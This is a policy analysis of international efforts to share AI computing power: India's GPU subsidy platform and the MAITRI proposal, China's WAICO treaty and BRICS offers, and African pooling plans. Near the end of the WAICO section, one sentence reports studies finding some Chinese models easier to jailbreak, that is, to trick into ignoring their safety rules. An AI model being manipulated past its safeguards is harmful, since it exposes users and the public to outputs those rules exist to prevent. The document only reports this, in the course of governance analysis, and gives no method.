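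The number of approved hours is also small. By August 2026 the mission had granted 9.3 million GPU-hours to 237 projects, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). The average project got about 39,000 hours, enough to run four or five GPUs for a year. All 38,231 GPUs could supply the 9.3 million hours in about ten days. The figure probably leaves out the large allocations to companies that train foundation models, since the 7,418 GPUs in use could supply that many hours in less than eight weeks.

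telecomlive blames slow installation, slow allocation and users' lack of money. Takshashila Institution argues that the subsidy has replaced a financial barrier with an administrative one, because cheap GPUs require vetting and vetting takes time. Users also have trouble once they are approved. Abhijeet Kate, a cloud consultant, told Singh that a seven-day limit on leases puts fine-tuning runs at risk, and that founders want predictable access more than a lower price. Subbarao pointed to past downtime on AIRAWAT, an Indian supercomputing system for AI, and said that many of the platform's GPUs are better suited to inference than to training frontier models.

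In October 2026 a senior official conceded to Business Standard that "there is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now". In response, the government has agreed to let providers sell computing time to customers anywhere in the world at commercial rates, as the industry had asked. It will also buy five years of GPU time from the winners of a new bidding round for 10,000 GPUs and allocate it as people apply.

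The second change moves the risk of idle machines from the companies to the taxpayer. Ten thousand GPUs running for five years would provide 438 million GPU-hours. Buying all of them at the earlier average bid of ₹115 would cost the government about ₹50 billion, nearly half the mission's original budget, and give it a strong reason to find users, possibly including foreign ones.

### The models trained so far

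The platform has produced usable models, even with most of its GPUs idle. The government has selected 12 proposals for large multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text, and eight for small language models. According to ANI, the Bengaluru start-up Sarvam AI has released models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, and Gnani.AI has released a speech-to-speech model. ANI also lists a video generator from Avataar AI and a family of multilingual models from BharatGen, a group led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay.

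Other countries would benefit from these models if they could download them, but the platform's rules do not guarantee that. The applicants keep the intellectual property, and according to Takshashila Institution they do not have to release their models or data. The government has looked for a financial return instead. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* reports that the government may receive that stake in exchange for subsidised compute. At the reported valuation of $1.5 billion, the stake would be worth $15–30 million.

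Sarvam has also announced a service that will run open-weight models from other developers, including Chinese ones. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, in *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, think it is fair to question whether a company with preferential access to public GPUs should build a business on foreign models, but they are more concerned about the policy that made this commercially attractive. Sarvam's plan shows that coalition members with their own compute may still prefer to run someone else's model.

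### The charter and MAITRI

The proposal to share such resources internationally came out of preparations for the February summit. India set up seven working groups and chaired the one on "democratizing AI resources" with Kenya and Egypt. Saurabh Garg, the secretary of India's statistics ministry, led the group. More than 30 countries took part, according to Singh and Garg's *Can AI Resources Be Democratized?* (2026). The first meeting, held online on 6 November 2025, lasted 90 minutes. In the issue note in its *Administrative Circular for the 1st Virtual Meeting* (2025), the Government of India asked participants for practical ways of "pooling and sharing of AI infrastructure" and suggested that shared compute hubs could expand the market for AI worldwide.

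The group produced two things, a charter on the "democratic diffusion" of AI and the MAITRI platform. They have different standing. The charter appears in the summit's declaration, which 90 countries, the European Union and a United Nations agricultural fund endorsed. The endorsers include the United States and China. In the text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), they "take note of" the charter as a voluntary and non-binding framework with three aims:

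- to promote access to foundational AI resources;
- to support innovation that is relevant locally;
- to strengthen resilient AI ecosystems while respecting national laws.

The declaration took note of the charter, which in United Nations usage means acknowledging it without approving or disapproving. The claim in the notes to Singh and Garg's discussion that the declaration adopted the charter is therefore too strong. The passage does not oblige any country to supply GPU time or money. The declaration does not mention MAITRI, and it uses the word "pool" only once, for a separate network of scientific institutions that would combine their AI research capabilities.

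Garg presented MAITRI the next day at a session on public-interest compute. He described six pillars: compute, capability, collaboration, connectivity, compliance and context. He defined compute as making GPUs affordable and reliable for countries outside the few places where they are concentrated, and capability as skills, joint research and shared standards. He covered the other four more briefly. He spoke of connecting innovators with compute, and of governance firm enough to earn trust but flexible enough to suit different societies. He also mentioned open-source components that countries could adapt without becoming dependent on a supplier.

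The platform would be voluntary, non-binding and modular. A country could, for example, contribute datasets and use other members' models without offering any compute. At another session that day, Garg said the platform "has been suggested" and would operate "on a non-commitment level" (Digital Watch, *Collaborative AI Network*, 2026). These terms would make it easy for governments to join, but every government could join hoping that another would supply the GPUs.

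Garg wants MAITRI to be a digital public good that countries can "adopt, customize, and build upon". The model is India's digital public infrastructure, such as the Aadhaar identity and UPI payment systems. That model works well for software and data because a second country can copy them at almost no cost to the first. India could share its compute portal's code and application rules in the same way. GPU-hours are different, since an hour used by a Kenyan laboratory is unavailable to an Indian one. The design Garg described does not settle who would pay for those hours or who would get them.

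He may not see compute as the most important part. At the second session he called data the raw material of AI and said that compute "is perhaps something that we can acquire". He spent most of the speech on how to make government data easy to find, trustworthy, compatible and usable. He also expected smaller, specialised models to eventually reduce the need for computing power.

### No foreign users so far

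There is no public sign that any country outside India has received GPU time through MAITRI, or that India or anyone else has agreed to pay for it or host the machines. The notes to Singh and Garg's discussion, published in May 2026, three months after the summit, still described the real work as about to begin. The Statesman's *India AI Summit pushes ‘democratic diffusion’ of technology* (2026) reports that Kavita Bhatia and Anurag Deb, two officials working on IndiaAI, also wrote after the summit that the task was now execution. Their examples of shared compute were India's domestic ones.

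The summit session launched a report, *Opening Up Computational Resources for New AI Futures*, according to NeGD's *AI Resources Must Be Directed Towards Clearly Defined Public-Interest Outcomes* (2026). This report was also a working version, open for comments until 31 March. Deepali Khanna of the Rockefeller Foundation opened the session by asking what concrete commitments the participants could make that year, but the next steps in Digital Watch's summary include no commitment of GPU-hours, funding or a site.

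India could meet Africa's yearly need of 2.5 million GPU-hours with less than 1% of what its 38,231 GPUs could deliver in a year. Those hours would cost about $5 million at three times India's subsidised rate, which is roughly the global average by Vaishnaw's comparison, compared with $34 million at the African rental price. At the session, Shikoh Gitau asked how much of the need India could supply and said that a United Nations Development Programme office in Italy had offered 1.5 million hours. Garg, who was on the same panel, gave no figure for India.

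The plan to let Indian providers sell abroad could give foreign users access to these GPUs sooner than MAITRI does. A university in Nairobi could rent one as an ordinary customer, but it would have to pay more than the L1 price because officials regard that price as subsidised and do not want foreign buyers to benefit from it. It would also have no say in how India allocates GPU hours.

Even under a generous version of MAITRI, the other members would depend on India, which would control the machines and itself relies on foreign chips. Nvidia's H100 and H200 made up at least 77% of the GPUs in the first round, and the other manufacturers that Business Standard names are also American.

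The Takshashila Institution's proposal for reforming the domestic platform might suit an international one better. It would give users vouchers to spend with any cloud company that meets common technical standards, provided the users publish the resulting models and data. A donor could issue such vouchers to researchers in several countries, who could choose a data centre near home. Other members would at least get the models in return, but somebody would still have to fund the vouchers.

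### Underused data centres and "diffusion"

Martin Tisné warned of "white elephants" as part of a wider argument at the summit session that it was possible to "overplay" compute. He feared that data centres would stand idle in countries that lacked data in their own languages and models suited to local needs. He wanted more money for the unpaid volunteers who maintain basic open-source software, and called the lack of progress on sharing personal data safely "a complete tragedy".

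India's experience supports Tisné's worry about idle machines, but only partly supports his explanation. The country has thousands of AI developers and a supply of projects, including more than 500 proposals for foundation models, according to PIB. Telecomlive attributes the low use to delays and money. But Subbarao agrees with Tisné that data matters. He told Singh that even 50,000 H100s would not help a developer with too little text in Indian languages. A coalition would have to deal with both problems, and slow approvals are probably easier to fix than a shortage of data.

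Nobody on the panel really disputed Tisné's point. Gitau agreed that governments should prepare their staff, data and uses before buying machines, and has a second index that rates countries' readiness. Shaun Seow also thought compute "a bit overrated". He suggested that donors subsidise it and that buyers pool their demand to negotiate lower prices, without having to own a data centre. Garg had said earlier that India's aim was "intelligent prioritization" of compute for research and innovation, rather than rationing. He ended by saying that more time should go into frameworks for sharing models, talent and data.

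Vilas Dhar, president of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, an American funder of public-interest AI, objected to the word "diffusion". It reminded him of trickle-down economics, the idea that everyone eventually benefits if the rich get richer. He said technology executives at the summit had been announcing data centres in India but had little to say when he asked who would benefit. He called diffusion a passive concept and wanted institutions that would actively help communities use AI for problems they had chosen themselves.

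He was criticising the executives, and he praised Garg's work. But his criticism is also relevant to the charter, which uses the word "diffusion" too. The charter's supporters mean something more active by it. Bhatia and Deb define democratic diffusion as wider access to compute, data and ways of putting AI to use, as opposed to concentrated resources. At the next session, a moderator gave another defence, based on the work of the political scientist Jeffrey Ding. In her account, German scientists made many of the early discoveries in chemistry, but the United States gained more from them because it spread the knowledge through its industries. Developing countries could likewise gain from AI invented elsewhere.

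That is a reasonable answer to Dhar's complaint about the word, but a less convincing defence of the charter. Countries that benefited from other people's inventions needed engineers, schools and companies to put them to use, and a voluntary text provides none of these. Dhar asked which institutions the participants should build over the next 12 months, but the session ended without an answer.

He also doubted whether computing was the best use of scarce electricity. Ten years ago, he said, no development leader with a spare gigawatt would have used it for computation of uncertain economic value. He accepted that countries wanted to depend less on American AI, but thought they should do so by exchanging services with one another instead of each seeking self-sufficiency. Countries with spare compute could use it to help others build skills and infrastructure. He expected critics to call this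 naive. The electricity argument is stronger against gigawatt campuses than against a small pool for researchers, which needs very little power.

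## The China-led organisation WAICO and the BRICS proposal

India has thousands of idle GPUs but has not promised other countries any time on them. China has taken a more formal approach through the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which by China's count has 38 founding members, including China. So far, WAICO consists of a signed treaty and plans for a headquarters in Shanghai. The treaty does not appear to oblige any member to supply compute, and there is no public figure for how much China would supply.

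### From a speech to a treaty

Li Qiang, China's premier, proposed the organisation on 26 July 2025 at the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai. A few days later, *China's WAICO proposal and the reordering of global AI governance* (Xu, 2025), an opinion piece from the state broadcaster CGTN, called the plan "a geopolitical signal". No other government had formally announced that it would join before the signing a year later, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

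On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 states signed the agreement establishing WAICO at a ceremony in Shanghai attended by UN Secretary-General António Guterres. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Dominica signed on 30 July and seven more states signed the next day, according to 央视新闻's *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026). The full list of 37 signatories comes from *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* by SESEC, an office that follows Chinese standards policy for European standards bodies.

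| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30–31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia and Russia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| North, West and Central Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Senegal | Sudan, Togo |
| East and Southern Africa | Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, South Africa, Zambia | Tanzania |
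| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

India, Nigeria, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates are not among WAICO's signatories. Kenya is the only one of the three countries that chaired the working group behind MAITRI to have signed. China is the only signatory that makes AI chips in large numbers, so the others have little to pool except money, data and demand.

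The count had risen to 38 by 9 November 2026, when a foreign ministry spokesman gave that figure without naming the newcomer (曹 and 孙, 2026, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*).

### What the agreement requires

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean in Greece, goes through the agreement article by article. The agreement limits WAICO to civilian AI and gives it two organs, a Council and a Secretariat. The Council makes decisions at plenary sessions of the members, and the Secretariat carries them out. The Council also elects its chairperson, with regard to geographical balance, and can set up further bodies and working groups.

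The Council first tries to reach consensus. If that fails, it can vote if at least two-thirds of all members attend, and a decision needs two-thirds of those present and voting. With 38 members, the quorum is 26, and 18 votes would be enough if exactly 26 members voted. If all 38 voted, a decision would need 26 votes, and 13 members could block it. Magliveras describes no veto or weighted votes, so on paper China would need 12 allies to block a decision in a full vote.

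Magliveras worries about decisions made while membership is small, because the agreement enters into force after only three ratifications. He writes that in a Council of three, two members would make a quorum and one could carry a decision alone. That is true only if the other abstains, since a decision needs two-thirds of the votes. His figure of 13 votes in a Council of 29 is also one too low unless somebody abstains. His worry is still reasonable, because two or three governments could adopt the rules of procedure and the budget before most signatories have ratified.

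China became the first country to ratify the agreement when the standing committee of its legislature approved it on 6 November (全国人民代表大会常务委员会, 2026). By mid-November there was no sign of the other two ratifications. Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) notes that a Brazilian minister, Esther Dweck, attended the signing, but Brazil's signature does not yet bind it to pay anything.

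Once the agreement is in force, members will pay annual contributions. The Council will set these on a scale based on the Universal Postal Union's, which has ten classes and an extra one for the least developed countries. The Council may also consider a country's ability to pay. WAICO can earn revenue from its projects, and it can take money from other governments, companies and individuals if the Council approves and the gift does not distort the organisation's purposes. A member can leave with a year's notice but must still settle what it owes.

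None of the provisions Magliveras describes requires a member to supply compute. The closest is a platform to match supply and demand among members, which is one of WAICO's six functions. A university in Lusaka could use it to find a Chinese cloud company, but the two would still have to agree on a price. The other functions include training, an open-source ecosystem, and the alignment of strategies and technical standards. The Council could later create a compute programme and fund it from the budget. Poorer members could push for one if they had enough votes, but they would then have to persuade the larger contributors to pay for it.

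### The action plan and the missing compute offer

The conference that followed the signing ended on 20 July 2026 and produced an action plan on AI cooperation and development and another on ethics. According to CCTV Finance's *“China’s Proposal” Opens a New Chapter in Global AI Development and Governance* (2026), the documents contribute to a framework of "inclusive access to AI computing power" and shared data. The phrase comes without a number of GPUs, a price or eligibility rules, and no offer with these details seems to have followed.

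China was more specific about training, promising 5,000 places for people from developing countries. *Why Sovereign Infrastructure Is Emerging as the Next Competitive Advantage*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, describes the pledge as funding for 5,000 research projects. This looks like a mistranslation, since a United Nations official who welcomed the pledge spoke of training. Xi also announced seminars, cooperation centres with other regions and an AI weather warning system, as Veronika Blablová notes in *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a set of expert comments from the Slovak research institute CEIAS.

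Five thousand places is a large number compared with the 11,000 African data scientists whose access to GPUs Tsado and Lee studied. How much the places improve access depends on who gets them. An engineer who learns to adapt an open-weight model can make better use of cheap or old GPUs. A short seminar for officials would do less for access, and an engineer who goes home to a laptop and a free Google account still has too little computing power.

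Changing that would not take much compute. Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips implies that China has a total of about 2 million H100-equivalents. Shikoh Gitau's figure for Africa's yearly training and research could be covered by 285 GPUs, about one seven-thousandth of that total. But Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* calls compute a "real constraint" on Chinese developers themselves, which may be why training places came first.

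### Xi's proposals at the BRICS summit

Xi Jinping made further offers in New Delhi on 12–13 September 2026, at the yearly summit of BRICS. On the first day he proposed an initiative on AI and industrialisation, according to Hindustan Times' *China will lead creation of open source AI for Brics* (2026). On the second he presented five proposals on trade and technology. Deng (2026), in *China, India share objective interests in AI co-op*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, gives the parts that concern AI:

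- China would lead in setting up a BRICS open-source AI community.
- It would support joint work on developing and applying large language models.
- It would hold seminars and training courses.
- It would push for a "digital ecosystem cloud platform", with training and technical exchange.

The cloud platform is the item most likely to involve compute. The proposal as reported could mean that China would reserve a pool of machines and let researchers from other members apply for time on them, or that Chinese companies would sell cloud services through a website. It includes no size, budget or opening date.

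Xi also invited the BRICS countries to join WAICO. Most had already joined, so the invitation was mainly for India, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates. The summit's joint declaration did not explicitly endorse his AI proposals. It called in general terms for international cooperation to make AI accessible, safe, secure, inclusive and reliable, according to *Xi pitches AI vision at BRICS summit as China competes with U.S*, the BRICS Information Sharing & Exchanging Platform's summary of a Japan Times report. BRICS works by consensus, so one member's doubts would have been enough to prevent an endorsement, and the omission doesn't show how many members had them.

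India, the host, had reasons to be that one. Hindustan Times' *Xi's open-source AI pitch* (2026) reports that India used its own AI summit in February to propose a path between Washington and Beijing. That path consists of the voluntary charter and MAITRI, so it comes with no more GPU-hours than China's alternative, but India would set the terms.

Indian commentators were split. Deng reports that the Indian Express thought the Chinese plan could give developing countries another option besides American proprietary systems, while the Times of India raised worries about security and dependence. Before the summit, Sagar Vishnoi of Future Shift Labs had warned in the Hindustan Times that a country does not become sovereign by moving its dependence from Western suppliers to others. The Chinese analysts Deng interviewed also disagreed about the prospects. Xiang Ligang, who heads an industry alliance,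 thought open-source models were among the easiest places to start because Indian developers could adapt them instead of starting from scratch. Hu Zhiyong, who directs a centre for Indian studies, expected mistrust to get in the way, citing India's habit of screening Chinese technology on security grounds.

China will host the next summit in 2027, and state media have suggested AI, the digital economy and green development as themes. The host usually writes the first draft of the declaration, so the open-source community will probably reappear in it. India could still insist on vague wording, but that would not stop China from opening a cloud platform with any members that wanted one.

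### The case for joining

WAICO's supporters argue that developing countries have too little influence over global AI governance. *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper 经济日报, says that these countries are seriously under-represented and that the technology is advancing while the rules remain fragmented. In his speech to the Shanghai conference, reproduced in BRICS Africa Channel's *2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference*, Xi said that AI should be "a symphony of international cooperation" and not one country's solo.

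Supporters also stress that China sets no political test for membership. Any state may apply and the agreement sets no criteria, though the Council must approve each application. The mix of signatories supports this claim, as it includes Brazil and Senegal as well as Myanmar and Belarus. A government can join without changing its laws or giving up its American cloud provider. At the BRICS summit, China contrasted this approach with other countries' use of blacklists and technology curbs.

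In the CEIAS collection, Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis and the think tank Bruegel, writes that Chinese models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 approach frontier quality at a fraction of Western list prices. They are also open-weight, which matters more to a health ministry in a poor country than a slightly higher benchmark score. Blablová adds that American policy on foreign access to the strongest models has changed quickly and confusingly, so China may seem the more predictable partner.

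Some delegates in Shanghai also wanted less talk of regulation. Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia, said that governance was "not about regulating at the very beginning" and that countries first had to be able to take part in the AI economy. *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access* (Chen, 2026) also quotes him as saying that Mongolia was ready to develop AI with other countries, including China. Mongolia is not on the August list of signatories.

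The models are the most valuable thing on offer, but a country does not need to join WAICO to get them. India has not joined, and the Indian start-up Sarvam still plans to run Chinese models. Membership also does not guarantee access to the next generation. Asia Society mentions reports that Beijing was considering export limits on advanced models. WAICO could help countries run the models, which requires machines and trained people, but so far it has made detailed promises only about training.

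### Dependence and standards

Critics expect the organisation to tie its members to Chinese suppliers and rules. In *China's Pivot on Global AI*, Arindrajit Basu (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, describes Beijing's AI diplomacy as moving from infrastructure and technical standards towards a wider effort to remake global norms and institutions. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a group that defends free expression, explains in the CEIAS collection how that could work without binding rules. An institution that trains officials, sets standards and coordinates research gradually shapes what governments regard as normal practice, and they then promote it in more influential forums. Caster regards the lack of political conditions as part of the problem, because China's principle of cyber sovereignty leaves human rights law with no real power to limit how a state uses AI.

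Blablová doubts that WAICO is mainly a body for setting norms. On present evidence, it seems to her to group under one organisation things China already does with individual countries. But she thinks it may open channels for Chinese AI, and that norms may spread more through infrastructure and models than through documents. An earlier BRICS venture gives some support to the view that WAICO has a commercial role. In July 2025 an AI centre run by China with BRICS launched a committee of companies, whose first publication was a framework to guide AI companies expanding abroad, according to the Shanghai government's *Key alliances launched to boost China-BRICS AI cooperation* (2025).

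If members write Chinese technical standards into their procurement rules, Chinese companies will already comply and others will have to adapt. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) argue in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* that this would lower barriers for Chinese exporters and raise costs for American ones. Their argument is chiefly about American interests. A ministry in Zambia need not be concerned about an American company's higher costs unless the company stops bidding and the remaining supplier raises its price.

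A member's dependence would vary with what it takes. A downloaded model creates little dependence, because the member can run it on chips from Nvidia or other makers and can replace it with a rival model in a few weeks if its applications are not too closely built around it. A data centre is harder to replace, because software written for Nvidia's chips must be reworked to run on Huawei's, and vice versa. The owner also needs spare parts, updates and engineers from the supplier for years. A cloud platform in China would leave the member with the least control, much as an API does.

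Buyers of Nvidia's chips already depend on a US supplier. A Chinese-made alternative could reduce the risk that a US government decision stops a project, and a government with two possible suppliers can bargain. This benefit disappears if the second supplier's terms forbid or discourage buying from the first.

Blablová raises a further objection, citing studies in which some leading Chinese models were easier to jailbreak (trick into ignoring their safety rules) than comparable Western ones. She suggests that WAICO could help by encouraging stricter tests. García Herrero is concerned that free models earn their developers very little. Competition has reduced profit margins, and investors have pushed down the prices of Chinese technology shares even as the models improve. If the developers run short of money, they could stop releasing new free models, whatever Beijing has promised its partners.

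### Evidence that would decide between them

SESEC leaves open whether WAICO will be pluralist or simply spread Chinese-led standards. That is fair, since no Council is in session and WAICO is not yet running any programme of its own. Several details that should become public over the next year or two would help settle the question.

The most direct evidence on access would be an offer that states the number of GPU-hours, the price and who chooses the users, followed by figures on how many hours people outside China had used. The usage figures matter because pledges can far exceed use. On India's platform, users were running about a fifth of the GPUs that suppliers had promised. Ten thousand hours used by a laboratory in Dakar would therefore be better evidence for the programme than a much larger pledge.

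The contracts that come out of the matching platform would help show whether members are becoming dependent on Chinese suppliers. If Malaysian, Brazilian or American companies won a fair share, that would count against the critics' view that the scheme is for promoting Chinese suppliers. Awarding almost every contract to Chinese companies would support the critics, but not conclusively, because Chinese suppliers may simply be cheaper. It would then matter whether members could move their data and models elsewhere, and whether they had to buy Chinese equipment to get training or subsidised compute.

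The standards themselves will be easier to judge. The Council may adopt existing international standards, or it may adopt Chinese drafts with few changes. A decision against China's stated preference would be good evidence that the other members' votes count. A budget that China did not pay for almost entirely would also be good evidence, since a secretariat with one main funder seldom ignores that funder. Blablová notes that little is known about the funding. The scale of contributions and any list of outside donors should provide some of the missing information.

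Finally, members have to get something that non-members do not. Kenya signed and Nigeria did not, yet both can download the same Chinese models and buy from the same Chinese companies. If Kenyan researchers had noticeably cheaper compute than Nigerian researchers by 2028, WAICO might deserve some of the credit. But the cheaper compute could also have come from one of the other suppliers now competing in Kenya, so the comparison would be useful only if the compute hours could be traced to the programme.

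## African governments' plans to pool compute

Kenya signed the WAICO agreement and Nigeria did not, but the two are partners in African schemes that don't depend on China or India. In July 2026 they and three other governments joined the mobile phone industry in a project on AI for African languages. In October Nigeria proposed linking its GPUs with those of Kenya, Rwanda and Senegal. Most of the continent's governments have also endorsed the idea of a $60 billion fund. But Africa has very few public GPUs to pool, and researchers in one African country have difficulty using a cluster in another.

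### Nigeria's proposal

The director of Nigeria's National Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics (NCAIR) made the proposal while representing the communications minister at a conference in Abuja, Camara reports in *Infrastructures IA*. The ministry led the conference, which took place on 21–22 October 2026 and was devoted to shared African compute, according to the organisers' website, *Build Africa's Shared Compute & AI Infrastructure*. The director said that if the four countries connected their GPUs, they could develop large language models that none of them could run alone. Whitehead (2026), in *Nigeria Proposes Pooling Africa's Compute for Large-Scale AI Work*, describes a broader aim, to let researchers across the continent do large-scale work.

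This form of pooling is harder than sending each job to a free cluster, because the four countries would have to spread a single training run over several sites with a method such as DiLoCo.

It is unclear which machines Nigeria means to pool. Most of the country's new AI capacity belongs to companies. Techpoint Africa lists a 38-megawatt data centre that Airtel's subsidiary Nxtra is building in Lagos, a GPU extension that MTN planned for late 2026 at a cost of $240–250 million, and a Kasi Cloud campus. Nigeria's sovereign investment authority backs the Kasi campus, so the government may have some influence there. The campus's first 5.5-megawatt phase could power about 4,200 H100s if it ran nothing else.

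The government would have to rent a company's GPUs, or offer the owner something in return, before it could lend them out. Renting 100 H100s for a year at the African price of $13.55 an hour each would cost about $12 million. The conference organisers wanted to draw up a roadmap for governments to give African multinationals incentives to take up AI infrastructure, which suggests that they expect companies to bear part of the cost. The conference's sponsors include the Ford Foundation and Luminate, but sponsoring it does not commit them to paying for a cluster.

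It is also unclear how a researcher in Kigali would apply for computing time in Abuja. Rwanda, Senegal and Kenya may not have agreed to take part, so for now the plan is best treated as an invitation to them from one government.

### The machines that Africa could pool

The most useful public inventory is the Africa Compute Tracker, an online map that Manouan, Anagbah and colleagues (2025) introduce in *Take the Train*. They compiled it from manufacturers' reports, academic papers, government records and company partnerships. It covers machines that were running by September 2025 and could perform more than 0.2 petaFLOPS, or 2×10^14 operations a second, a threshold low enough that a single H100 would meet it. For each country, the map shows the best type of GPU and the highest capacity. Anyone can report a missing machine through a public form.

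Manouan and colleagues cite another source that counts up to 35 supercomputers in 11 African countries, but most rely on CPUs and do traditional scientific work such as weather forecasting. Their own table of machines with GPUs has only five entries. The last column of the table below converts the GPUs into H100-equivalents, based on their rated speed at 16-bit precision.

| Country | Machine | Published speed (petaFLOPS) | GPUs | H100-equivalents |
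|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morocco | Toubkal | 3.15 before upgrades | about 20 A100s and 12 H100s | 18 |
| Senegal | Taouey | 0.54 | 48 V100s | 6 |
| South Africa | Lengau | 1.03 | 36 V100s | 5 |
| Tunisia | DGX A100 | 5.0 | 8 A100s | 2.5 |
| Côte d'Ivoire | Unnamed | 0.32 | 24 K80s | 0.1 |

The published speeds are a poor guide because they mix different kinds of arithmetic. Manouan and colleagues rank Lengau below one DGX-2, a server that Nvidia released in 2018, even though Lengau has 36 V100s and a DGX-2 has 16 of the same chip. Lengau's figure is for the slow, precise arithmetic that weather models need, while the DGX-2's is for the faster arithmetic used in AI. The published Ivorian speed is more than twice what the paper's own numbers imply. At 5.6 teraFLOPS each, 24 K80s come to 0.13 petaFLOPS, which is too little to qualify for the tracker.

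Together, the five machines have about as much computing power as 32 H100s, or four modern servers. Running all year, they could provide about 280,000 GPU-hours. That is more than twice Shikoh Gitau's figure for Africa's current supply, but a ninth of her estimate of what the continent needs. The 100-billion-parameter training run from the earlier example would take 22 years on these machines.

Senegal is the only one of the four countries in Nigeria's plan that appears in the table, and its 48 V100s have about as much computing power as six H100s. Even this comparison overstates their usefulness, because V100s lack features that some of the best methods for speeding up language models require. The partners' pool would be weaker than a single server with eight H100s unless they can add company machines, or public ones that the tracker has missed.

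The tracker has certainly missed some installations. Manouan and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out unpublished private clusters, planned sites and chips from companies other than Nvidia, and that many African installations are impossible to verify. The Nigerian data centres alone could make the table out of date, but they belong to companies, so the gap in public machines would remain.

Manouan and colleagues attribute the shortage partly to electricity, since fewer than half of Africans have a reliable grid connection and diesel backup power is expensive. Skilled staff are also scarce, because fewer than a quarter of African students take degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and many graduates emigrate. They also blame an American system that sorted countries into tiers for chip exports, though the US government announced in May 2025 that it would scrap it.

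They advise renting for now, building modular data centres over the next one to three years, and eventually setting up joint facilities like those of EuroHPC, the European programme behind LUMI. They base the case for renting first on the example of a four-person team that needs a server with eight H100s. Owning the server for three years costs $800,000 to $1 million, while renting it costs $103,000 to $600,000 a year if the team uses it 70% of the time.

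That range is too wide to show whether renting or owning is cheaper. Renting costs less than half as much as owning at the low end and nearly twice as much at the high end. The African price of $13.55 per GPU-hour is above the range and would bring the three-year cost to about $2 million. Renting therefore makes sense for a team that can use cheap GPUs abroad, but a team that has to keep its data in Africa may do better to buy.

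In the same example, staff salaries of $120,000 to $200,000 a year make up around half the cost of owning the server. The same staff could run dozens of servers, so four countries that shared one site would pay much less per GPU than four countries with a server each. Manouan and colleagues do not develop this argument for pooling, which favours a joint facility over the network of national clusters that Nigeria has proposed.

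### ATLAS Umoja AI

The July project, ATLAS Umoja AI, involves more governments than Nigeria's proposal, but it shares knowledge and data instead of GPUs. It began as a project of the GSMA, the global association of mobile network operators, which announced in October 2025 that it would develop African language models with research groups, AI companies and operators including Airtel, MTN, Orange and Vodacom (GSMA, 2025). The partners meant to fill gaps in compute, data, talent and policy.

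The GSMA's (2025) terms of reference, issued that December, give compute its own workstream to "identify and address barriers" to using large amounts of compute for training and inference. They do not commit any partner to supplying GPUs. Under the terms, the partners will research commercial models but keep them out of the workstreams' discussions, presumably because the operators compete with one another. A 12-month pilot was meant to find a way to sustain the alliance in the long term.

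The GSMA has since moved all of these activities to ATLAS Umoja, according to its project page, *In Africa. By Africa. For Africa*. The project launched in Abuja on 24 July 2026 with the digital ministries of Benin, Kenya, Namibia, Nigeria and Togo and four technology companies: Awarri, Zindi, Pawa AI and Mozisha. Its members will share "expertise, datasets and best practice" (GSMA, 2026). The announcement does not mention shared compute or specify which models the members intend to build or where they would train them.

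ATLAS Umoja AI builds on N-ATLAS, a language model that Nigeria's government developed with Awarri. Bosun Tijani, Nigeria's communications minister, said he was proud to see it evolve into a continental project. That could mean one model for many languages, or a set of national models that borrow N-ATLAS's methods. Whitehead (2026), in *GSMA and Five African Governments Launch ATLAS Umoja AI*, calls N-ATLAS a template, which fits the second reading better. The GSMA says the project will complement national AI programmes, so members are free to keep building their own.

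Members can still do some useful training without shared compute. By the formula used earlier, further training an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters on a billion tokens of text in a member's own languages takes 4.8×10^19 operations, or about 33 hours on one H100. Even Senegal's old V100s could probably do it in a day or so. A billion tokens of good text in Ewe or Oshiwambo would be much harder to find than the GPU time, and shared datasets help members find that text.

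Compute becomes a problem when people start to use the model. Giving each of Nigeria's 110 million internet users 1,000 tokens a day from an 8-billion-parameter model would take about 1.8 million GPU-hours a year, on the same assumptions as the earlier estimate for a larger model. That is about 200 GPUs running continuously, several times the capacity of the five machines in the tracker's table.

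Mobile operators might be willing to pay for some of this. Angela Wamola, the GSMA's head of Africa, said that services in everyday languages would tackle two of the biggest obstacles to internet use, a lack of digital literacy and a lack of local content. More internet users mean more customers for the operators, and Airtel and MTN are both building data centres in Nigeria. In October 2026 the GSMA signed a partnership with the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) to improve access to compute in Africa (Whitehead, *UNDP and GSMA Partner on African AI*, 2026). Neither the operators' possible funding nor the partnership allocates GPU-hours to the ATLAS Umoja models.

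### The $60 billion fund and the Africa AI Council

In April 2025, at the first Global AI Summit on Africa, in Kigali, African governments adopted a declaration that called for a $60 billion Africa AI Fund. The fund would invest public, private and philanthropic money in infrastructure, companies, training and research. The governments also called for an Africa AI Council, led by Smart Africa, an alliance of governments that works on digital policy.

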